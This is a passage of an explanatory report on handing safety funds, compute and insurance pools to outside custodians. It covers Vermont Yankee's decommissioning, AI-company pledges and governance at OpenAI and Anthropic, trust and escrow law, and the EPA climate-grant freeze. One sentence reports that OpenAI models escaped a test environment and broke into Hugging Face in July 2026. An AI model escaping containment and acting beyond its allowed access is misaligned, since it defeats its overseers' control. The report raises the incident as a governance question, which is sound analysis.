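# Entrusting safety funds, computing power and insurance pools to non-state custodians

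## What it means to entrust an outside body with both the money and the task

Companies, industries and governments sometimes set money aside for a safety task and give an organisation outside the state both the money and the duty to complete the task. Owners of American nuclear plants have done this to have their reactors demolished. Since 2023, people concerned about the risks of artificial intelligence have proposed or set up comparable arrangements for research money, computing power and insurance capital. In this report, a *pool* is any such asset set aside for a stated purpose.

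The sale of Vermont Yankee, a closed nuclear power station in Vernon, Vermont, is a clear case. The plant began operating in 1972 and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC* (2018), shut down permanently on 29 December 2014. Entergy, the energy company that owned it, planned to leave it standing while the clean-up fund grew, and to start dismantling it in 2053 or possibly as late as 2068. Instead, Entergy sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition company. As the Vermont Public Utility Commission set out in its *Order Approving Acquisition of Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, Inc* (2018), NorthStar would receive the site, the spent fuel and more than $500 million in trust funds, and would have to clear most of the site by the end of 2030. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also approved the transfer of the operating licence.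 The sale closed on 11 January 2019, and the Southeast Compact Commission, in *Vermont Yankee Sale from Entergy to NorthStar Completed*, called it the first of its kind in the nuclear industry.

By September 2026 the reactor building was gone. NorthStar's executive chairman said the job was "99 percent done", with $8.5 million left to finish it, according to VTDigger's *Vermont Yankee decommissioning is nearly complete* (2026). That is the company's own figure, and the NRC must still review the site before anyone can reuse it. NorthStar must also look after the 58 casks of high-level nuclear waste on the site until the federal government collects them.

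### Five roles

| Role | What it consists of | At Vermont Yankee |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Pays into the pool | Mainly Vermont's electricity customers; Entergy for a smaller restoration fund |
| Custodian | Holds the pool and decides, within its rules, when to spend it | NorthStar |
| Deliverer | Does the work | NorthStar for 75 to 80 percent of the cost, specialist firms for the rest |
| Beneficiary | The people for whose sake the pool exists | Residents of Vernon and of the state |
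| Enforcer | Has the legal right to make the custodian keep to its terms | The NRC, the Public Utility Commission and two state agencies |

Entergy handed the pool over, but most of the money had come from a fee on Vermont electricity customers, as VTDigger reported in *Taxes take bite out of Vermont Yankee cleanup fund* (2016). Entergy acquired the fund along with the plant in 2002, and the Public Utility Commission understood that Entergy had added nothing to that main fund since. The terms take some account of the customers' contribution, because anything left in the main fund at the end goes to the plant's original owner, for the benefit of electricity consumers.

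One body can fill several roles. NorthStar is the custodian and, for most of the work, the deliverer. The State of Vermont is both beneficiary and enforcer, since the 2018 terms name it as a beneficiary of the restoration money and give its Department of Public Service 30 days to object to certain payments. This combination seems healthy, because the state has its own reason to object if the work goes badly. A custodian that is also its own enforcer is more worrying, because nobody outside can hold it to the terms.

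Being a beneficiary does not in itself give anyone power. NorthStar had always said that the town would have a say in the future use of the land. But when the company leased the site to PowerTransitions, a Texas energy developer, town officials said they had had no input, as NEPM reported in *Energy development company inks lease deal for Vermont Yankee property* (2026). Vermont's citizens' panel for the plant can comment and advise, but it has no authority to direct the work, as the Vermont Department of Public Service noted in its *Vermont Yankee Decommissioning Status Update* (2025).

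### Holding the pool, doing the work, or both

Before the sale, Bank of New York Mellon held the clean-up fund as trustee but had no duty to dismantle a reactor. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017), the bank had to give the NRC 30 days' notice of any payment, and a senior NRC official could block it, though the agency had never told Entergy that it intended to do so.

A contractor is in the opposite position. The 2018 plan gave the cutting-up of the reactor vessel to Orano, a nuclear services firm that had already done the same job on a similar reactor in Germany. NorthStar would pay its outside specialists fixed prices. A firm in that position can lose money on its own contract, but it doesn't control the fund, and ordinarily a shortfall in the fund is somebody else's problem. (Vermont didn't leave it quite there: the terms required a $25 million guarantee from Orano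 towards completing the whole project.)

NorthStar takes on both the money and the task. *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 12 No. 25*, from the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor, contrasted this with the older arrangement, in which owners either did the demolition themselves or hired someone to do it. It reported that the new owners expect to work faster and more cheaply, and to profit from what is left in the trust fund when they finish.

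Even when an outside body is entrusted with both the money and the task, a bank usually remains involved as trustee. Holtec Palisades (2022), the decommissioning company for a reactor in Michigan, named Northern Trust as trustee in its trust agreement. But having a bank as trustee does little to settle who decides on spending. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, a plant owner who has begun decommissioning and started drawing on the fund for it need not notify the NRC of each further payment. From then on, the company doing the work makes the spending decisions in practice, within the limits of its licence and agreements.

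### What joining them gains and what it risks

Speed was the main attraction for Vermont. The Vermont Public Utility Commission found that NorthStar's timetable was more than 30 years ahead of Entergy's. Entergy had promised the state that once it judged the fund adequate, it would seek permission within 120 days to start work, but it didn't expect the fund to be adequate for decades. NorthStar thought it could do the radiological work for about $498 million and restore the site for about $25 million. Once the regulators had approved the sale, NorthStar could act on its own estimates and would bear the loss if they were wrong.

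A contractor might have offered Entergy the same price, but Entergy would then have kept the licence and the risk of anything the contract left out. Some of the speed probably came from giving one company both the money and the task, and some from hiring a specialist that was confident in its own price, but a single case can't show how much each contributed.

Accountability also improves. When one company holds the licence, the fund and the tools, a regulator knows who is responsible if the work is late, and the company can't blame someone else for releasing the money slowly. Because the money is already set aside, nobody has to argue for a new budget each year. Under the NRC's rule, it may go only to decommissioning and the fund's own running costs until the work is complete, unless it moves into another approved form of financial assurance.

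The main risk is a *principal-agent problem*, in which whoever pays for work (the principal) must rely on someone (the agent) who knows more about it and may gain by doing it badly. For example, when a car owner pays a garage for new brake pads, only the mechanic sees whether the old ones needed changing, and the mechanic earns more by changing them.

Any contractor presents this problem, but it gets worse when the contractor also controls the pool, because the principal can no longer simply refuse to pay.

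NorthStar's terms show how strong the incentive to work quickly and spend less can be. Its plan divided the job into more than 900 tasks, each with a fixed price that included a 10 percent allowance for surprises. NorthStar draws the full price of a task, keeps what it doesn't spend and covers any overrun itself. If it completes a $1.1 million task for $0.8 million, it keeps $0.3 million, but if the task costs $1.3 million, it loses $0.2 million. Thrift and skimping look much the same in the accounts, so someone has to be on the site to tell them apart.

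Vermont therefore pays to have NorthStar's work checked. The Vermont Department of Public Service reviews the company's spending every month, and its consultant visits the site regularly to confirm that the work has been done. NorthStar is paid only for work it has already completed. In December 2025 the department's consultants found NorthStar's account of its progress reasonable. They reported $47.7 million in the restoration fund and $3.3 million of restoration work still to do. If nothing else draws on that fund, about $44 million will remain. Under the 2018 terms, that money goes to NorthStar's own subsidiary once the Public Utility Commission certifies that the restoration is complete. Because NorthStar stands to gain from that certification, it is better that the commission issues it.

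A second risk is that the custodian fails. Entergy had assets of nearly $46 billion at the end of 2016, while NorthStar's parent company and its subsidiaries had a little over $380 million, less than the pool NorthStar was about to receive. NorthStar had also never led a nuclear decommissioning. If a company in that position goes under, the public loses the company doing the work and the manager of the money at once. The parent promised up to $140 million in support, but that promise relied on the same $380 million in assets, so it was weakest when Vermont would need it.

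The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, opposed the sale, arguing that the guarantees would not cover the clean-up if costs ran well past the estimate, for instance because of contamination nobody had yet found. The Public Utility Commission accepted that risk remained, but replied that waiting carried risks at least as large, and that these would fall on people who had never used the plant's electricity. It also relied on the other guarantees in the package and on the state's power to inspect. So far events have supported the Commission's position, though a project that comes in on budget doesn't prove that the risk of overrun was small.

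### The legal terms

*Ring-fencing* is the legal separation of the pool from the other assets and debts of the funder and the custodian, so that if either goes bankrupt, its creditors can't take the pool. The NRC requires an account "segregated from licensee assets" and outside the plant owner's administrative control, but it can make exceptions. In Vermont, it let NorthStar borrow up to $20 million at a time from the fund to look after spent fuel, even though that is not a decommissioning expense.

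The usual way to set a pool of assets apart is a *trust*. A grantor passes the assets to a trustee, who becomes their legal owner but may use them only for named people or a named purpose. The trustee owes a *fiduciary duty*, which means it must put the beneficiaries' interests before its own and take proper care. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies part of this duty for clean-up funds held by plant owners that are not regulated utilities. The trustee must invest as a prudent investor would, unless other law sets the standard, and may not buy the plant owner's securities.

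A fiduciary duty differs from a *duty to deliver*, which is an obligation to achieve a stated result. The trustee of a clean-up fund can fulfil its fiduciary duty by investing carefully, paying out only on proper requests and following the rules, even if nobody touches the reactor until 2068. The obligation to demolish the reactor has to come from a licence, a contract or the terms on which somebody gave the money.

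*Escrow* is narrower than a trust. A third party holds an asset and returns or forfeits it depending on whether someone keeps a promise. NorthStar agreed to put $55 million into an escrow account as security for its work. It agreed to deposit $30 million when the sale closed and the rest later, in amounts equal to 10 percent of each invoice. NorthStar can withdraw money only if two state agencies approve.

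*Agency* means acting for someone else, on their instructions, without owning what one handles. NorthStar uses this form within its own group, where one subsidiary owns the plant and the fund, and pays the costs of another that does the work as its agent. Since both belong to the same parent, neither is much of a check on the other.

The meaning of *foundation* varies by country. In much of continental Europe it is a legal person with assets and a purpose but no owners. In the United States it is usually a charity funded by one donor, family or company, and its legal form is a corporation or a trust. An *endowment* is a pool of money that its holder intends to preserve, spending only the income or a small share each year. A clean-up fund, by contrast, should end up close to empty. A *mutual* is an insurer owned and funded by the parties it insures. These forms differ a good deal in who can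 sue over a broken term.

### Which bodies and which pools

A body is non-state here if no government owns it or directs its day-to-day spending. Charities, foundations, industry associations, mutuals, private trustees and ordinary companies all qualify. NorthStar, a company controlled by a private equity firm, is non-state even though it is heavily regulated. The NRC's rule also lets plant owners keep clean-up money in a government fund, so a state custodian is a real alternative.

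The type of body affects what the agent stands to gain. A company can keep a surplus for its owners, as NorthStar hopes to. A charity can't, but its staff may want the next grant, which gives them a reason to report success. An industry association answers to the members who paid, which is a problem if its task is to find fault with them.

Three kinds of pool matter for AI safety. One is money for research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. The lesson from Vermont applies least well to this pool. NorthStar's terms could specify that foundations be removed to four feet below ground and that the radiation dose from the site be no more than 15 millirem a year. Nobody can yet specify the results of AI safety research that way, so a fixed price for a finished result is hard to set, and somebody has to judge work whose value may stay in dispute for years.

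A funder can also hand over *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train, run and test AI systems, in the form of chips, reserved capacity or credits. A custodian can count hours of compute more easily than it can measure research progress, but chips lose value as better ones appear. The same chips can test a model for dangerous behaviour or train a more capable one, so the custodian has to control what people do with the compute as well as how much of it they use.

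Insurance capital, finally, is money held to pay for harm. Its custodian may go years without a large claim and then face one bigger than the whole pool. The duty to deliver here means paying valid claims, and much of the work is setting premiums, inspecting the insured companies and deciding in advance who pays when the capital runs out.

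## Deciding whether a pledge should leave the pledger's hands

A company that pledges resources for AI safety can manage them itself or give them to a state agency or a non-state custodian. Most pledges begin in-house, since a company can announce one in a blog post and start work the same week. Its researchers also know its models better than anyone else. The weakness of keeping the resources in-house is that the company can reconsider the pledge every year.

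A state agency answers to elected politicians and can often back its requests with law. It also depends on those politicians for its budget, which is partly why 58 casks of waste are still at Vermont Yankee. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, electricity customers paid into a federal fund, and the Department of Energy was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. But Congress had to approve the spending each year, and the planned repository in Nevada ran into political opposition.

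A government may also be in a dispute with the company. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, resisted letting the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February 2026 and the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic seems very unlikely to have handed that government a safety pool a month later.

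An outside body, such as the AI Safety Fund that several AI companies and philanthropists started in 2023, can in principle avoid both problems. Whether it does depends on who appoints its directors, who can close it and who can take it to court.

### The commitment problem

A *commitment problem* arises when someone makes a promise that suits them now but that they will have good reason to break later. This can happen even when they sincerely intend to keep the promise.

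Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and pledges 2,000 of them to safety research for four years. Using those chips for its products instead would earn it an extra $20 million a year. The pledge brings it goodwill from regulators and makes it easier to hire good researchers, which together are worth $30 million a year. The company therefore gains $10 million a year from the pledge and sincerely intends to keep it.

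A year later a rival releases a better model and chips become hard to buy. The same 2,000 chips would now earn $100 million a year, while the goodwill is still worth $30 million. If the company weighs only these two figures, it will take the chips back.

A company can break a pledge of computing power without announcing it, by approving requests slowly or by relabeling work it would have done anyway as safety research. If outsiders can't tell, the company keeps the goodwill as well as the chips, which is why a vague promise is much easier to break than an exact one.

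Other people can foresee this, so they discount the promise from the start. A researcher who doubts that the chips will arrive may take another job, and a regulator may decide not to rely on the pledge. Being unable to bind itself therefore hurts a company that sincerely wants to do the research, which gives it a selfish reason to give up control of the pool.

The problem is worse for compute than for money. A company under pressure from rivals can often raise more cash, but it may not be able to buy more chips that month at any price. That pressure is probably also greatest in the months when careful testing of new models matters most.

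Anthropic's own record illustrates how much timing matters, because a company loses less by waiting when it is ahead. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between Anthropic's founders and its oversight trust had helped them hold the model back for several months, but that they had felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

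Since then Anthropic has gone public, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He may well mean it, but so did the company in the example, and a listed company sees within minutes how its investors react to a delay.

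### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known promise of this kind that may have been broken concerned compute, and part of the trouble is that it is unclear whether it was broken. In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a team for *superalignment*, its term for ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to this work over the next four years.

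OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured, so outsiders couldn't work out how much the pledged 20 percent was. It also gave no schedule, so it could have handed over a quarter of the total each year, or almost nothing until 2027, and still kept the pledge. Because the pledge counted only compute secured by July 2023, the team's share would shrink as the company added more. If OpenAI's capacity tripled, the pledge would amount to less than 7 percent of it, even if the company kept it in full.

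The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported the second remark and the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had "a lot more to do".

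Later that month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20 percent. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI had published no figures that could confirm or refute their account.

Altman restated the pledge in the summer of 2024, writing that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". But the pledge from the previous July was for a new effort on one research problem, over a four-year period. The restatement extended it to anything OpenAI counted as safety and dropped the four-year period.

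The new version was more generous in one respect, since 20 percent of all current compute would be far more than 20 percent of what OpenAI had in 2023. It was also much easier to meet by relabelling existing work. A company that sells a chatbot has to filter harmful requests anyway, and it could count that filtering as a safety effort.

OpenAI held the compute it had pledged, decided how to use it and was the only party that could check whether the team had received its share. It could probably have fixed much of this while keeping the compute, by publishing the quantity and schedule and letting an outside auditor confirm delivery each year. The company could still have broken its promise, but the public would have known.

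### What an outside custodian changes, and what it costs

Once a custodian owns the pool, the company can't get it back by quietly refusing a request. It has to persuade the custodian, replace the people who run it, or go to court, all of which are slow and tend to attract attention. In the example above, the company takes the chips back because breaking the promise brings in $100 million and costs $30 million, and a custodian would raise that cost.

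Giving a custodian legal control doesn't always make a pledge more likely to be kept. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, as it was entitled to do, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned against the decision. According to TIME, the board reinstated him five days later, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The board couldn't run an AI company without its employees and its main investor.

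An owner can also change a company's leadership and structure around the board meant to guard its mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The brand's politics then became expensive for Unilever. After boycotts began in July 2021, seven American states sold Unilever holdings from their pension funds, Fortune (2026) reports. Unilever later fired the brand's chief executive, having "informed the Independent Board", and eventually spun off its ice cream businesses.

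Handing over a pledge has drawbacks even when it works. The most serious for AI safety is probably lost expertise, because much of the research needs access to unreleased models and to the people who built them. OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 dealt with this by contract. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to lend its nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models and research the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two can't agree. The term is sensible, but a custodian may find it awkward to criticise experts it borrows from the funder.

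Moving a pledge to a separate custodian can also add delay and overhead. The same nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, needed its own finance chief and director of operations. Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it was still looking for an executive director in March 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found in September that it still had no chief executive.

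Public accountability may also weaken. Voters can remove the politicians who direct an agency, and in many countries anyone can ask to see its records. Citizens have no such powers over a private trust. But if the pool would otherwise stay inside a company, the public would have little control over it anyway.

### The OpenAI Foundation

By the end of 2026, the largest pool with some connection to AI safety was the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed in October 2025. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

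Little of this is firmly committed to safety. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", without saying over how many years. In March 2026 Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That sum also covers jobs and community programmes, and AI resilience includes biosecurity and children's use of AI as well as the safety of models. The Foundation's website lists civil society and philanthropy as a third priority, alongside curing diseases and AI resilience.

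A billion dollars is less than 1 percent of the $130 billion stake. Boston 25 News noted in October 2026 that American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5 percent of their endowment a year. That rule may not apply here, but as a yardstick it would mean $6.5 billion a year. In the Foundation's defence, it has only just begun hiring, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell quickly. But at $1 billion a year, paying out the $25 billion would take until about 2051.

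The Foundation also controls the company, OpenAI Group, because it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. That power is only useful if the Foundation's own directors are willing to use it against the business. In mid-2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all but one of them, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. In July the Foundation announced two more, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who observes the company's board without a vote. Going by those announcements, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

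The memorandum with California requires that within a year at least one "current" director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment meets this requirement if "current" means anyone who is a director when the year is up, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI's page describes a second director who will "transition" to the Foundation alone, which fits the stricter reading better.

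OpenAI says it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This has some merit, since two boards at odds could leave nobody clearly in charge during an emergency. The critics reply that a nonprofit which never disagrees with the company isn't overseeing it. Not For Private Gain adds that the businesses Vélez and Vince run are prominent OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out that the company's own board determines who counts. OpenAI didn't respond when CalMatters asked for details of any safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

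The overlap matters most for safety decisions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can halt the release of a model. Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback, which is evidence that the arrangement works. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that this committee of part-time directors had any staff of its own.

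The Foundation also gets richer as OpenAI does, and the warrant strengthens the effect by rewarding extreme growth. A director who delays a model for safety slightly cuts the Foundation's budget for curing diseases. This is perhaps the strongest reason not to give one body both the shares and the power to delay models.

Unlike the 2023 compute pledge, this arrangement has an outside enforcer. The California Attorney General supervises charitable assets and can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission. But the memorandum sets no amount or timetable for grants. An attorney general could therefore act fairly easily on the missing board seat but would find it much harder to act on slow payment of the $25 billion.

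### Anthropic's fund and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has put its money and its oversight in different places. On 18 October 2026 it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which it would commit 5 percent of its shares. That stake is worth over $50 billion at the company's current value of more than $1 trillion. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund would receive another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline, but only if the board agreed.

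The fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so in this report's terms the pool doesn't leave the pledger's hands. Zvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, that the fund's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, so it would have no say in how the company is run. Safety isn't the fund's declared focus either. Anthropic mentioned donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI, and ruled out lobbying and political giving.

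Anthropic chose this form for its flexibility. A company can pay individuals directly, which an ordinary American charity often can't, and Anthropic thinks that disruption to jobs may call for "bolder approaches". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accused it in remarks carried by Boston 25 News of seeking public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, made the milder point that the announcement was more an intention to act later than an act now. He seems right, since the pledge was subject to a stockholder vote and Anthropic promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Anyone counting on the money should look for the result of that vote and the rules on who decides the grants.

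There is one modest incentive to let go. Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when it moves the shares to a public charity.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the fund and almost its opposite. It elects four of Anthropic's seven directors but has no money to spend, because its special class of stock carries no economic rights, NDTV Profit reported from the filing. (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described the trust's financial claim in the original design as already "very small".) The trustees therefore gain nothing when the share price rises, and in this respect they are better placed than the OpenAI Foundation to insist on a costly delay. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can elect and remove the directors who can.

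Anthropic bases its argument for the trust on company law. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so every form of accountability pushes directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Giving a vote to people with no financial interest counters that pressure. TIME reported that during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic.

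The critics mostly ask who can dissolve the trust, which takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that in a fight over an important safety decision the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Both groups have large stakes to protect, worth more than $20 billion for each founder and an estimated $232 billion for the employees together. But any one founder can block the dissolution, so the trust is harder to dissolve than the criticism suggests.

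Enforcement looks weaker. As Anthropic's advisers described the terms in 2023, the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. These are the parties the trust is meant to restrain, and the public could not enforce the agreement.

The trustees also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. This keeps investors from picking the trustees, but nobody outside the trust can easily replace them if they become inactive. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, counted five places on the trust, one of them vacant. Zvi objects to who sits on it because he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

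Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

| Arrangement | What is in it | Who holds it | Who decides | Who outside the company can enforce it |
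|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge (2023) | 20 percent of compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent of OpenAI and a warrant | The Foundation | A board of eleven, nine of them also company directors | California's attorney general, but with no deadline for grants |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (announced 2026) | 5 percent of Anthropic, without votes | A company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic, until it publishes other rules | Nobody named in the announcement |
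| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The right to elect four of seven directors, and no money | The trustees | The trustees | Large, long-standing stockholders, on the 2023 terms |

### When handing over is worth it

Someone weighing a handover can begin with four questions.

1. Will the promise become more expensive to keep? A grant that the company pays in full this year needs no custodian. Four years of scarce chips probably does.
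2. Would a cheaper fix do? If the amount is exact and an auditor can confirm it, the threat of embarrassment may be enough.
3. Can outsiders do the work? Research that needs daily access to unreleased models will suffer if it moves. Grants to universities, or money to compensate people for harm, will suffer much less.
4. Could the custodian refuse the funder and survive? If the funder can replace its directors, cut off its staff or dissolve it, handing over may change little.

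Suppose a company pledges $100 million for research and, if it keeps the money, has an even chance of diverting $40 million to something else. The expected loss is $20 million. An outside custodian would cost $5 million to run and waste another $8 million because it knows less about the models, for a total of $13 million. If the custodian removes the risk of diversion entirely, handing over the money yields a net saving of $7 million. But if the company could still divert the money half the times it tried, the custodian would prevent only $10 million in expected losses at a cost of $13 million, and the company would do better to keep the money and hire an auditor.

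## Choosing a legal form that protects the fund

A company or government handing over a pool must decide who will legally own it. That choice determines who can go to court if the money is misused and whose creditors can claim it. It also affects how easily the funder can *recapture* the pool, meaning take it back or redirect it after the handover.

Most arrangements use one or more of five legal forms. The table gives the usual American rules. Other countries' rules differ, especially for foundations.

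| Form | Who owns the pool | Who can sue to enforce the purpose | If the funder becomes insolvent | If the custodian becomes insolvent | How the purpose can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable charitable trust | The trustee, for the stated purpose only | The attorney general, a co-trustee and, in many states, the funder | Its creditors can't reach the pool, unless it made the gift when it was already in trouble | The trustee's own creditors can't reach the pool, and a court can appoint a new trustee | A court changes it, usually because the old purpose has become impossible or wasteful |
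| Independent foundation | The foundation | The attorney general and the foundation's own directors; the funder only if the terms allow it | As for a trust | The foundation's creditors can claim its assets, though gifts for a restricted purpose may be safe | The board amends it within charity law; restricted gifts need the donor's consent or a court |
| Grant agreement | The recipient, once the funder has paid | The funder and the recipient | The recipient must queue with other creditors for unpaid instalments | The recipient's creditors may reach the money, unless the terms set it apart | Both sides agree, or the funder uses a termination clause |
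| Account at a bank acting as agent | Whoever the agreements name, usually the funder or the recipient | The parties to the agreements | Its creditors can claim the pool if the funder still owns it | If the bank fails, cash above the insured limit is at risk | Whoever may instruct the bank changes it |
| Subsidiary of the funder | The subsidiary, which the funder owns | Normally nobody outside the group | Creditors can take over the subsidiary and sell it or close it | The subsidiary's creditors come first | The funder changes it |

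An irrevocable trust generally protects a pool best, because neither the funder nor the trustee can treat it as its own. But the timing of the gift matters. Suppose a company puts $500 million into a trust in March and goes bankrupt in December. If it was solvent in March, its creditors should have no claim on the money. If it was already unable to pay its debts, the bankruptcy court can order the trustee to return it. Federal law covers such gifts made up to two years before the bankruptcy, and many state laws cover about four.

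A foundation can lose the pool in more ways than a trustee can, because it has more freedom to hire staff, sign leases and borrow. If it can't pay its debts, its creditors can collect from its assets. A subsidiary, such as the one Anthropic plans for its Public Benefit Fund, offers some protection from the parent company's creditors but almost none from the parent company itself.

If a bank holds the fund, the choice of assets also matters. Deposit insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, a tiny fraction of a large pool. Treasury bonds that the bank holds in custody remain the customer's property if the bank fails.

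The right to sue is useful only if someone uses it. An attorney general's office may supervise thousands of charities and has little reason to look closely at one that nobody has complained about. A funder can make enforcement more likely by naming an additional enforcer in the trust deed, ideally a body that knows the subject and can afford lawyers.

### Twenty billion dollars at Citibank

The US Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, which paid for clean energy, combined a grant agreement with an account at a bank acting as agent. Its legal structure is relevant to AI safety funds because the funder tried to take the money back within a year of awarding it.

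Congress created the fund in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had until 30 September 2024 to commit the money (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*). In April 2024 it awarded about $20 billion to eight nonprofits, which would lend to and invest in projects such as energy-efficient buildings. Climate United Fund received the largest award, $6.97 billion.

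The written terms of the grant agreements protected the nonprofits well. According to the district court's opinion in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (FindLaw), the EPA could end a grant if the recipient had lied about its eligibility, or if there was credible evidence of fraud, bribery or a similar offence. It could also end a grant if the recipient fell seriously behind, but only after making written findings and giving the recipient a chance to correct the problem. The agreements did not list a change in the agency's priorities as a ground for termination.

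Each nonprofit's money went into a Citibank account in the nonprofit's name, under an *account control agreement*, a three-way contract that lenders often use. For example, a lender may let a shopkeeper use her bank account freely, while the bank agrees to follow the lender's orders if she stops repaying her loan. Here the EPA was in the lender's position. Citibank had to pay out when a nonprofit asked, unless the EPA sent a "Notice of Exclusive Control".

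Another contract, to which the nonprofits were not parties, made Citibank a financial agent of the US Treasury. Citibank (2025) told the court that, although the money was in the nonprofits' names, this contract required it to follow the lawful instructions of the Treasury, which had funded them, and gave it a "fiduciary duty of loyalty and fair dealing to the United States".

### The freeze

Lee Zeldin became head of the EPA on 29 January 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Two weeks later he said publicly that Citibank "must immediately return the funding". On 17 February the FBI wrote to the bank recommending a 30-day freeze because of possible fraud. Citibank complied, although the FBI had not ordered it to. In early March the Treasury told the bank to make no payments until 9 March, and the EPA then told it to stop until further notice.

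Citibank defended itself by citing its duties as the government's agent. It did not cite a Notice of Exclusive Control, the formal step that the nonprofits had agreed to, so the government seems to have frozen the accounts without one. Citibank argued that the documents had to be read together, and that the nonprofits' rights to their accounts were therefore always subject to its duties to the Treasury. It also pointed to a clause in the account agreements that let it rely on instructions without checking whether they were valid.

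Climate United sued on 8 March. On 11 March, the day before the first hearing, the EPA terminated the grants in near-identical letters that cited concerns about fraud and waste, and "misalignment with the Agency's priorities". But the agency conceded in court that the nonprofits that sued had not breached their agreements. When Judge Tanya Chutkan asked for evidence of fraud, the EPA provided none and turned to more general concerns about oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong* (2026).

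### Contract or statute

Much of the litigation has been about which court should hear the case. The choice of court largely determines what the nonprofits can win. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award a lump sum, but it can't order the government to keep a grant in place. The sum might also be small, because it is unclear how much a charity itself loses when it can't lend out money meant for other people.

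The EPA argued that this was an ordinary contract dispute. It said the government could break a contract as any private party can, and that the nonprofits could at most claim damages.

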